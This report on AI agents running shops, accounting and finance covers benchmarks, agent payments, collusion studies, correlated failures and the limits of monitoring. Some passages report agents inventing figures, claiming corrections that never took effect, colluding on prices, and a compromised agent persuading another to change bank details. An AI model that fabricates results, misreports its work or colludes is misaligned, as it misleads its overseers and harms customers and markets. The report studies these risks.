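In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The founders say they want to find out what such agents can handle, not make money from retail.

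Luna found contractors, interviewed applicants and chose the stock. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, describes some of the results. The agent kept ordering candles. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put them on sale in the shop. More seriously, errors in the staff rota closed the shop for several days.

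The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. New shops often lose money at first. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, and one employee working eight hours at $22 an hour costs $176. If the $500 refers to sales, only about $74 a day is left to pay for the goods, which seems far too little.

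The shop doesn't appear to have recovered by the autumn. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to an account of a visit under a headline that described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. One visit is weak evidence, and there is no similar shop with a human manager and the same rent for comparison.

The main sources for these trials are Andon Labs and Anthropic, which both have an interest in the results. Anthropic sells the model that ran the shops, and Andon Labs sells its expertise in testing agents. Both have disclosed embarrassing failures, which makes their reports more credible, but outside researchers did not design the trials or audit the accounts.

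### What large firms would need to show

Running a vending machine is much simpler than running a freight company or a car factory. Some manufacturers told McKinsey that they use agents in their supply chains, but their answers don't show whether the agents place orders themselves or draft them for a buyer to approve.

Company statistics about agents can be hard to interpret. If a freight broker announced that its agents had answered a million requests for quotes, readers still wouldn't know how many loads arrived late, how often the broker overpaid for a lorry, or how many quotes a person corrected before they went out. If a retailer reported a 10% cut in surplus stock after introducing agents, the improvement might be due to better forecasting software installed at the same time.

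A convincing test would randomly assign similar products or warehouses to either agents or the firm's existing software. It would report the worst weeks as well as the average, and count the orders that went out without approval. Neither the trials above nor McKinsey's survey did this, so they provide no independent support for a claim that agents run purchasing or freight at a large company.

### Shelves, stock records and contracts

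Luna can't open the shop door, stack shelves or stop a thief, so it hired two people to do these jobs. Project Vend also relied on people to deliver goods and fill the fridges. Robots may eventually do this work. Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Agibot planned to have six robots stock shelves and prepare food in a day-long livestream in early November. This was a company demonstration, and a day is too short to show how often such robots break down or what they cost to maintain.

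Poor data may be harder to overcome than the lack of hands. In Vending-Bench 2, the system automatically adds every delivery to the agent's stock record. In a real shop, goods break, disappear or end up on the wrong shelf. Suppose the record shows 12 jars of honey, the rule is to reorder at 10, and thieves have taken all 12. No one can buy honey, so the record stays at 12 and the software never reorders. An agent with the same record would make the same mistake unless it noticed that sales had suddenly stopped and asked someone to look. Luna can ask its staff for photographs, which is an easy partial solution for one shop but hardly practical for a network of warehouses that belong to different companies.

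Other firms also have to accept what an agent agrees to. Claudius and its supervisor were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. At Andon Market, Andon Labs holds the lease and legally employs the staff. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the pay. Similarly, importers usually answer to customs for a wrong declaration, even if someone else filled it in.

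A supplier that has bought materials for an order may refuse to cancel it, or charge for doing so. A retailer could therefore let an agent reorder cheap goods that sell steadily, within a spending cap, and leave large or unusual orders to a human buyer. The buyer would probably still order garden chairs, for example, because a retailer orders them once a year and can't easily return 1,000 of them after a wet summer.

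## Financial operations

A firm that sends invoices has to record each payment, match it to the right invoice and check that its records agree with the bank's. Banks and insurers also check their clients' identities, decide claims, release payments and carry out trades. None of this work needs robots or warehouse staff. The table shows typical arrangements for five kinds of financial work, although practice varies between firms.

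| Work | What the agent receives | What it may do | Who approves | Reversing an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation and accounting | Bank statements, invoices, the ledger | Match records, draft or post entries | An accountant, often at month-end | Easy until someone relies on the accounts |
| Client checks | Identity papers, ownership records, sanctions lists | Clear an alert or pass it on | A compliance officer, for doubtful cases | The bank can close the account, but not recall money that has passed through it |
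| Claims | Claim form, photographs, the policy | Pay small claims, ask for evidence, recommend refusal | A claims handler, for refusals and large sums | Possible if someone notices |
| Payments | Approved invoice, supplier's bank details | Prepare or release a transfer | One or two authorised employees | Often possible for cards, rarely for instant transfers |
| Trading | Prices, news, a client's order | Choose the timing and size of trades | A trader, who sets limits in advance | Almost never possible |

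In client checks, an AI agent can score high on accuracy and still fail completely. Suppose a bank screens 10,000 applicants and should refuse 10 of them. Its software raises an alert on those 10 and on 490 others. An agent that dismissed all 500 alerts would be right about 98% of them, but it would approve all 10 applicants the bank should have refused.

Customers may complain when an AI agent wrongly refuses their insurance claims, but they probably won't when it overpays them, so complaints give the insurer a biased sample of the agent's mistakes.

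Financial firms automated much of their trading long before language models existed, and they know how quickly it can go wrong. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Because people have no time to step in once trading starts, the limits they approve in advance have to be right.

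### How a small matching error grows

Suppose two customers, Ash and Birch, each owe a firm $1,200. Ash pays in January. An AI agent receives the bank statement and the ledger, pairs each deposit with an unpaid invoice, and lists whatever is left over. Ash's payment has a garbled reference, so the agent matches it by amount and marks Birch's invoice as paid. The ledger's cash balance still equals the bank's, so the reconciliation passes.

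When Birch pays in February, the books no longer show an unpaid invoice for it, so the agent records the $1,200 as a new sale. In March the firm writes off Ash's debt. Sales and bad debts are now both $1,200 too high, and the firm may have stopped supplying Ash, which paid on time. The cash balance was right in all three months. One entry would have fixed the mistake in January, but by March the accountant has to undo a false sale and a false loss, and perhaps amend a tax return.

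Errors persist because each month's accounts start from the previous month's closing balances. A single $500 error stays at $500 until someone finds it. If the agent misrecords a $500 monthly fee and copies that treatment every month, the error reaches $6,000 after a year.

The AI company Penrose tested AI models on accounting in 2025 with AccountingBench, which uses a year of records from a real software company. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Twelve monthly errors of 1% would total only about 12%, so the later months probably went worse than the first. Models sometimes recorded transactions before establishing what the source data meant,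 then had difficulty correcting the entries.

Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may perform well for longer. But long tasks are a problem even within one month. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks 20,000 invoice lines against purchase orders. One slip can shift every later decision onto the wrong record, and a wrong final total doesn't show where the slip occurred.

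### Newer accounting tests

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. Experienced accountants wrote the tasks and listed the points each answer had to contain. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 56.4% of the points overall and 59.4% on reconciliation.

The models were much less consistent than these scores might suggest. Each model attempted each task eight times, and none got everything right in all eight attempts on more than 2.6% of the tasks. The best model got everything right at least once on only 21.5%. These figures understate how well agents would do on routine bookkeeping, because the researchers chose tasks from companies on which three earlier models had scored poorly. They also left out tasks in which an agent would need to ask a person a question. Each company's books stop at a single month-end, so the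 test can't show whether errors still build up over a year.

One practice task has a trap much like Ash and Birch. An agent had to reconcile a law firm's record of costs advanced for clients with its main ledger. Both showed zero, so the agent reported that they agreed. They matched because both omitted $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees, which the firm had recorded as an ordinary expense instead of as costs advanced for clients. The agent had found the bills but never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the costs.

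Among 74 failures by the three best models, none involved misuse of a tool, and most were errors of reasoning. In one case, an agent released a restricted $15,000 balance because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. A scaffold modelled on a real accounting product raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points. Larger budgets helped some models a great deal. Fable 5's score rose from 11.8% at $1 per task to 55.2% at $50. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came within four percentage points of that while spending about a sixth as much.

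In the spreadsheet work tested in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), 85% of the Claude and GPT agents' failed attempts came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement, and 13% came from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. Among all the agents tested, one kind of misreading was to pay staff a full month's salary twice a month. A check of the formulas could miss this mistake because the arithmetic may be correct.

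Automatic checks still help with totals. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to turn invoices, bank statements and contracts into ledger entries and a balance sheet. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. Some models wrote good entries but added them up badly. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the right balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but the balance sheet it reported was right in only 6.7%. When software recalculated the totals and showed the models how far off their figures were, exact-match scores rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three model families tested.

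The same feedback made smaller models worse at spotting contradictions between documents, by 13 to 52 points. A model told that its totals disagree may try to make them agree, when it should report that the invoice and the contract conflict. In a smaller set of trials, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents, which would matter to an auditor. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were not the strongest available when the study appeared.

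Agents can also report corrections that never took effect. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an agent noticed a wrong date on a bill and tried to change it, but didn't check the result. Its final summary gave the date as 20 March, while the system still had 19 March. At the end of a quarter, a one-day error can put an expense in the wrong quarter's accounts.

Clearer instructions prevent some failures. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) describes agents that could not open the files they needed and either stalled or invented the figures. When the instructions gave exact file locations and formats, the score on one task, adding up a client's assets, rose from 20% to 100%. The study covered only 12 tasks, but a bank's strict permissions could easily prevent agents from opening files too.

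### What the Finance Agent scores measure

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tests them on the work of junior financial analysts, which differs from financial operations. The models answer questions about public company filings, such as how long two retailers hold their inventory. An answer that gets an essential fact wrong scores zero.

Gemini 4 Argon led the final table of Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), dated 29 October, with 65.4%. The best score was 84.8% on questions about earnings but 34.5% on building financial models. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) includes the newer version 2.1, on which Claude Fable 5.2 had 69.5% on 25 November. The change of version may explain most of the rise, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.6% on the old version and 67.8% on the new one.

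Strength in hacking seems to go with strength in spreadsheets, which resemble programming, more than with skill at reading company reports. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy cyber range in every run, but its 60.7% on Finance Agent ranks 13th among the 15 models with detailed results. The older GPT-6 Astra, which also solved the range, scored 53.5% on version 2 of Finance Agent at $6.82 per question, while GLM 5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 57.9% at $0.10 per question. On a second finance test, which involves building financial models in Excel, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 76.0%, close to the best score of 77.4%.

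Operational finance work may be easier for AI models than analysis. The AI data company micro1 reports scores of 70–80% for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on treasury and operational finance tasks, but considers the models unreliable on questions about where a company should invest. The scores come from micro1's own benchmark, and 70–80% would be a poor success rate for releasing payments.

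### Pilots and production

Some of the best field evidence comes from accounting. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study that surveyed 277 accountants and analysed task data from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI finalised monthly statements 7.5 days sooner than those who didn't, and served more clients per week. Better-organised firms may have adopted AI first, which would exaggerate the effect. The accountants also remained in charge, so the study is better evidence for AI assistance than for autonomous operation.

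Anthropic's *Campfire accelerates accounting with Claude* reports a 90% cut in bank-reconciliation time for one software supplier's customers, but doesn't show how many errors remained or who checked for them. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents that calculate expenses due at month-end, review ledger balances and match invoices between companies in the same group. Giving each agent a narrow job limits the damage it can do, although an error can still pass from one agent to the next.

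At large banks, the reported uses range from assistants to agents with their own logins:

| Organisation | Date | Reported use | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | From 2024 | A general AI assistant for more than 200,000 employees | Production, with staff directing the work |
| BNY | Mid-2025 | Dozens of "digital employees" that check payment instructions and repair flaws in code | Production, under human managers |
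| Goldman Sachs | February 2026 | Agents for trade accounting and for vetting and onboarding clients, built with Anthropic's engineers | In development, with a launch planned |

BNY's case is the closest to Mako's forecast, since its agents have defined jobs and access to the bank's systems. But validating a payment instruction only checks the payment, and a wrong rejection usually just causes a delay. Goldman's project covers more of the process. AI Model Report, a website that tracks model releases, lists Goldman, JPMorgan, Citi, the insurer AIG and Visa as organisations that Anthropic has named as production users of Claude. The site doesn't describe what they use the model for, and production use can include employees drafting emails.

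Norway's sovereign wealth fund uses Claude to search data, follow news about 9,000 companies and help with shareholder votes, according to its chief executive. These uses all support decisions that people make, but readers can easily mistake such assistance for automation. He estimated that Claude had raised productivity by 20%, or 213,000 hours, Public Accountant reports. Those figures imply a total of about 1.07 million working hours, or around 600 full-time employees.

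The banks that prepared to try Mythos Preview wanted to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. An agent can find a flaw in payment software without processing any payments, and engineers can test its finding before they change anything. Such a trial may make a bank safer without automating any of its operations.

### Agents that can buy things

Consumers may let agents spend money before banks do, because card networks have begun building systems for it. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only under set conditions, so the agent never holds the card details.

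Google followed in September 2025 with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of open rules that works with cards and other kinds of payment. For example, a user who wants running shoes for under $120 by Friday signs a digital "mandate" that records the request and its limits. The agent finds a pair, and the shop prepares a second mandate with the exact item and price. The user signs this one too if they are present. Otherwise, the agent can complete the purchase on its own, provided it stays within the first mandate.

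The signatures make it harder to alter the order and easier to settle a dispute about what the user allowed, but they don't show whether the agent chose well. If the agent buys shoes in the wrong size for $119, it has kept to its mandate, and the buyer still has to return them.

In December 2025 Visa said that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases started by AI agents, which is pilot scale for a network that handles hundreds of billions of payments a year. When agents pay a company's suppliers, limits on payment size could reduce the largest possible loss, but a fraudulent invoice for an ordinary amount would still pass.

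### When agents make the same trades

If several funds use agents built on similar models, the agents may interpret news the same way and all sell at once. The price then falls, which gives them another reason to sell. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that agents trained on overlapping data could produce stronger and faster herding than in past markets, without any agreement between the firms.

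Human behaviour can be correlated without anyone intending it, as when investors copy one another in bank runs and panics. Simple software can also cause correlated behaviour. In October 1987, many US funds used "portfolio insurance", a rule that sold shares as prices fell, and the selling probably deepened a crash that took more than 22% off the Dow Jones index in one day. The new risk is that one model might shape decisions at firms that believe they are deciding independently.

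The effect could be weaker because funds give their agents different goals, data and loss limits. The agents' own randomness may also spread out their trades, since copies of one model placed quite different orders in the beer game under identical demand. This randomness offers less protection when dramatic news leads every copy to the same conclusion.

### Algorithms that learn to avoid competition

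Pricing software can learn to keep prices high without instructions to do so. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated a market in which algorithms set prices over and over, each seeing only past prices and its own profits. Each algorithm kept an estimate Q of how much profit each price would eventually bring, and updated it after every round:

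Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)].

s stands for the previous prices, a for the price just chosen and π for the profit it earned. The last term is the best result the algorithm predicts from the new situation s′, discounted by δ because it lies in the future. The learning rate α sets how much one round changes the estimate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

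which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the firms act as a single monopolist. The algorithms typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. To find out why, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price. Its rival cut prices in response, which made the deviation unprofitable, and then both gradually returned to the high price. That reaction is the important part of the evidence, because high prices alone could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn how to compete.

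*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines algorithmic collusion in financial markets. In its simulations, algorithms with private information about an asset's value learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition. When there was little random trading and prices revealed enough about what others were doing, the algorithms punished rivals that traded too much. In noisier markets, they also earned excess profits, but through a simpler mechanism in which they stopped trading aggressively after some bad results that were often just bad luck. In both cases, prices contained less information and other investors traded on worse terms.

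Neither result applies directly to language models. The algorithms in the 2020 study needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in an unchanging market. If a firm set one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years. Real markets also have new entrants, changing costs and rivals with different software. A language model doesn't learn by the formula above while it works, and it starts with extensive business knowledge.

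Language models could make algorithmic collusion worse, since they may already know how collusion works and not need to discover it by trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, agents that could message each other openly proposed price-fixing. These experiments show that language models can avoid competition in small artificial markets, but there is much less evidence about what they would do among thousands of traders.

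Silent coordination is hard to address under competition law because authorities usually look for an agreement, and algorithms that only react to each other's prices exchange no messages that would prove one. A supervisor could instead test the algorithms as Calvano and colleagues did, by forcing one to deviate from the coordinated price and watching how the others respond.

### What supervisors have done

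In a survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, UK financial firms reported that only 2% of their AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of similar models could lead firms to take correlated positions and amplify shocks. In October the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, published a report on how those authorities could monitor AI use and dependence on a few suppliers.

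In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of the year. The committee can't order such tests, so the decision rests with the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. A useful test might simulate the same sudden price fall for different firms' AI agents and compare their orders. Testing each firm separately would miss the main danger, which is many agents selling at once, because each agent's decision to sell could look sensible on its own.

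Reed and colleagues also expect the UK to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. This would bring them partly under financial regulation and require them to manage the risks they create for the firms that depend on them. Faults can also spread from a supplier to its customers outside finance.

### Who pays when an agent errs

In the UK, financial firms are accountable first to the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA requires them to achieve certain outcomes for customers, and in theory why they fail is irrelevant. Some senior managers are also personally responsible. According to Reed and colleagues, earlier FCA publications suggested that the regulator would be unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as a defence. The Mills Review, the FCA's 2026 study of AI in retail finance, leaves the matter to future reform of the liability rules.

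After its automated scoring wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, the Dutch tax authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because the authority had chosen to deploy the system and use its results. The case concerned data protection, but a bank that let an AI agent refuse clients could face the same reasoning.

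Enforcement is less strict than the rules suggest. A firm that follows official guidance may only have to correct a failure, and even good controls can't prevent every error. Reed and colleagues conclude that in practice firms face something closer to a duty of due diligence. They also note that detailed monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew about a problem, which may give it a perverse incentive to monitor less. In terms of the delegation formula, the firm would save on checking and avoid finding out how often its agent fails.

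The bank may fairly complain that the developer knows more about the model's weaknesses, but the developer doesn't know that the bank is using the model to approve transfers in a particular country. Reed and colleagues want regulation to cover developers and the companies that adapt their models, while leaving the main responsibility with the bank.

A United Nations model law on automated contracts makes a business responsible for deals its automated system enters into with another business, unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The law binds no one until a country adopts it. Where it applies, a seller probably could not hold a firm to its agent's bid of $1,000 for a $10 part, but could probably keep the money if the bid were $10.40.

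## How one fault or one attack reaches many industries

If a bank and a wholesaler both use agents built on the same model, one defect can stop them both at once. If they automate their work with different software, they will rarely fail on the same day. A defect that makes many separate users fail at once because they rely on the same component is a common fault.

A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each of *n* firms has daily losses with variance σ², and the losses of any two firms have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Adding up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, then dividing by *n*², gives the variance of the average loss:

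σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The second term shrinks as more firms join, but the first does not. If ρ is 0, the average loss of 100 firms has only 1% of the variance of a single firm's loss. If ρ is 0.3, the figure is 31%, and adding more firms never brings it below 30%. An insurer covering thousands of these firms would have results no steadier than if it covered three or four unrelated ones.

The variance alone doesn't show what a bad day looks like. Take 1,000 firms whose agents each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about 10 firms fail on a typical day, and a day with more than 25 failures comes less than once a century. Now suppose half of each firm's risk comes from one shared fault. The average is still 10 a day, but on most days only about 5 firms fail, and on about one day in 200 all 1,000 do. (The correlation in this example is about 0.5, the same as the shared part of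 the risk.)

Each firm's own records would show three or four failures a year whether the failures were shared or scattered, so a firm can't learn from its own history how much of its risk it shares with others. Failures that hit many firms at once also do more harm than the same number of scattered ones. A shop whose wholesaler is offline can usually order from another, unless that one is offline too.

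### A floor under the losses

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of risk for populations of agents. Nagaraj and Lee work for the Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and the views are their own. Its numbers are illustrative, and none come from real deployments.

They begin with a single agent and adapt a formula from banking. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share of the debt they would lose, times the amount owed. For an agent, the equivalent is

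expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach.

The probability of a harmful action grows with the number of steps, as does the chance of a failed run. Severity depends on how much of the damage people can undo. If a firm detects 80% of errors in time and can repair 90% of those, 28% of the damage remains on average. Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems the action can affect.

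Multiplying the averages of three factors underestimates expected harm if the factors rise together. For example, an attacker who tricks an agent into a harmful action may also hide the evidence and gain access to more systems. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

For a large group of agents, they split each agent's harm into a part of its own and a part from a shared shock. In their example, an agent's own harm averages 0.15 units, and the shock adds 1 unit to every agent's harm with a probability of 3%. Expected harm is therefore 0.18. To measure the danger, they use expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. With enough agents, the individual harms average out to 0.15 in every case. But the shock occurs in three of the worst five cases in every hundred, which adds 0.6. As a formula, the result is

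M·p/(1 − τ) + μ = 1 × 0.03/0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75,

where M is the size of the shock, p its probability, 1 − τ the share of cases that count as the worst, and μ the average individual harm. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so adding more can't bring the figure below 0.75.

The mathematics closely resembles the models that regulators already use for loan portfolios, and it follows directly from the assumption that one shock hits everyone. Nobody knows how likely that shock is. If its probability were 0.3% instead of 3%, the floor would be 0.21, only slightly above the average individual harm. This probability is the most important number and the hardest to estimate because, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge, an entire history may contain one such event or none.

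### Faults that spread from agent to agent

Agents can also fail together because a fault passes between them, for example through shared passwords or code. Suppose each agent has links to *c* others on average, and a fault crosses each link with probability *q*. Everything then depends on β = c × q, roughly the number of other agents to which one faulty agent passes the fault. If β is below 1, an outbreak dies out after a few agents. Above 1, it can reach a share S of the whole population, where

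S = 1 − e^(−βS).

With six links per agent and a one-in-five chance of transmission, β is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches 31% of agents. At β = 2, it reaches 80%. A small increase in connections near the threshold can therefore make a local problem widespread.

Two defences follow from the model. Running the agents on different AI models makes a fault that works on one agent less likely to work on the next, which lowers *q*. Dividing the agents into isolated groups confines an outbreak to one group, so with four groups the 80% falls to 20%. But an attacker who can start an outbreak in every group can still reach the full 80%. The calculation assumes that links form at random, whereas real networks have hubs such as large cloud companies. Nagaraj and Lee expect such networks to have a threshold too, but not at exactly the same point.

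Agents can also pass on a problem by talking to one another. A compromised purchasing agent might send a supplier's agent a plausible message asking it to change its bank details. In the model, such persuasion adds to β. If the technical links contribute 0.8 and persuasion contributes 0.4, the total is 1.2 and a large outbreak becomes possible. A security team that examined only the technical links would have found them safe.

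Using different models doesn't remove every shared risk either. If agents copy one another more when conditions are bad, they will move together even if they share no software, as human investors do in a panic. Nagaraj and Lee show that this copying is enough to produce a floor like the one above. In their example, splitting the agents into 16 separate groups cuts the excess risk from about 0.12 to 0.02, so the remedy works but needs many groups. The assumption that agents copy one another more under stress still needs testing.

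### Harm that nobody can undo

The paper's firmest conclusion is that monitoring does not prevent irreversible harm, such as a large transfer that no bank can recall, because an alert helps only if someone can then reverse the action. In the model, the chance of at least one such event within a time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), where Λ is the rate at which the events occur. The number of monitors and the sensitivity of their alarms do not affect this chance.

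Extra monitors may help little even where reversal is possible. The variance of their combined error follows the formula for the firms' average loss, with ρ as the correlation between the monitors' errors. Ten monitors that read the same log all miss what it omits, so most of them add very little.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that review can't intercept an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee classify a compulsory sign-off, such as a manager's approval of every large transfer, as prevention because the agent can't complete the action alone. Many firms would call that review and object that it does intercept such actions. But under Nagaraj and Lee's definition, the claim is only that a check on irreversible actions has to come before the action and be able to block it, which is hard to dispute.

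They find that a firm can lower the floor for this kind of harm by removing the dangerous ability from its agents or by reducing the share of agents that one common fault can reach. In their example, halving either the excess danger or the share of exposed agents lowers the floor from 0.30 to 0.16. A company uses the second method when it tests a new model version on a few agents before giving it to the rest.

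### How often models make the same mistake

The theory doesn't determine whether ρ is closer to 0.3 or 0.03. Some of the best evidence comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On the second, which offers more answers per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

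The 60% is a rate of agreement, not a correlation of 0.6. The table shows two invented cases with this rate, in which two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong.

| | Errors overlap only by chance | Errors overlap often |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 10 | 40 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer | 6 | 24 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, as a share of questions at least one gets wrong | 3% | 15% |
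| Correlation between their errors (ρ) | 0 | 0.33 |

A firm worried about simultaneous failures needs to know how often the errors overlap at all. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the measure in the fourth row, which accounts for both overlap and agreement.

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this second effect, because models that give the right answer are then marked wrong for the same response, and accurate models give the right answer most often. If the effect is real, few firms would want the safer option, because buying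 the best model from each of two suppliers gives less protection against shared errors than buying two mediocre ones.

Models from different companies may be less varied than they appear. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement connecting them. A customer who bought both to diversify would have gained almost nothing.

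*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in its study missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one question, they all chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. The models are now old, but the result is still a reason not to treat unanimous agreement among models as proof.

To see the effect on people, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rank real CVs against real job descriptions. They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have had no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% had none. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75%. The firms' choices therefore overlapped a lot but were not identical. The overlap is not necessarily all error, since some applicants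 may have been poorly suited to the job by any standard.

Agents at an insurer and a freight broker do very different tasks, unlike models answering the same exam questions, so their errors of judgement will probably coincide less across industries than within one. A shared weakness in reading dates might still affect both. Trading is an exception because many agents respond to the same prices, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds that the shared errors of capable trading agents leave some risk that doesn't average out.

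### How many firms share a supplier

Unlike an error of judgement, an outage stops all of a supplier's customers, whatever they are asking the model. Market shares give a rough idea of how many customers that is. In December 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

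If firms choose their suppliers in those proportions, two firms picked at random share a supplier about 28% of the time (0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21², plus a little for the smaller suppliers). If every failure is a supplier-wide outage, and suppliers fail independently and equally often, ρ is also about 0.28. If only half of the failures are supplier-wide, ρ is about 0.14. These figures are rough because the shares measure spending rather than numbers of firms and have probably changed since then, and because many firms use more than one supplier.

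However, suppliers don't always fail independently. On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reported problems, and each took two to three hours to recover, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. The big cloud companies reported no trouble. SpaceX said an outage at its computing centre in Memphis had affected xAI's chatbot Grok, and apologised to the other companies that use its computers. Anthropic had agreed in the spring to rent capacity from SpaceX, so the same outage may have disrupted Claude.

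OpenAI's problem seems to have been separate. The company blamed a routing error that began at around 7:43 a.m. Pacific time, 80 minutes after Anthropic first reported errors. Some users suspected that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. The timing is equally consistent with that explanation and with coincidence. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that none of the companies published a detailed account of the cause.

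The coding tool Cursor also failed that morning, and its maker blamed Claude and Grok. Cursor offers models from several suppliers, which can protect customers from an outage at any one of them. That protection is weaker if two of those suppliers rent computers in the same building, and customers have no easy way to find out whether they do.

Such mornings appear to be unusual. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports data from Ookla, a company that measures internet services, on days when user complaints about an AI service exceeded ten times their normal level. The leading services had 51 such days between them in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier. Claude had 39 of these days and ChatGPT had 2, so ChatGPT had no such spike on at least 37 of Claude's days. Complaints are an imperfect measure of downtime, but these figures suggest that a second supplier would help a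 great deal in ordinary outages.

### The CrowdStrike update

The best-known case of one fault disrupting many industries did not involve AI agents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for a program that runs deep inside Windows. The update made the program read a 21st value from a list that held only 20, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some broadcasters went off the air.

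Those 8.5 million machines made up less than 1% of all Windows computers. The damage was widespread because CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organisations that run its software on important machines. The failure of an AI model with 3% of the market could therefore cause more disruption than the failure of one with 30%, if the 3% included the payment systems of several large banks.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians then had to repair many of the machines one at a time, which took days. A faulty model would be easier to replace, since it usually runs on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can restore the previous version for everyone. But CrowdStrike's update stopped computers from working, while a faulty agent may keep running and making mistakes. If 1,000 firms each have an agent that releases ten payments a minute, and a fault corrupts one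 payment in a hundred, the agents will send 7,800 wrong payments in 78 minutes, and restoring the previous model won't reverse them.

### One attacker, many victims

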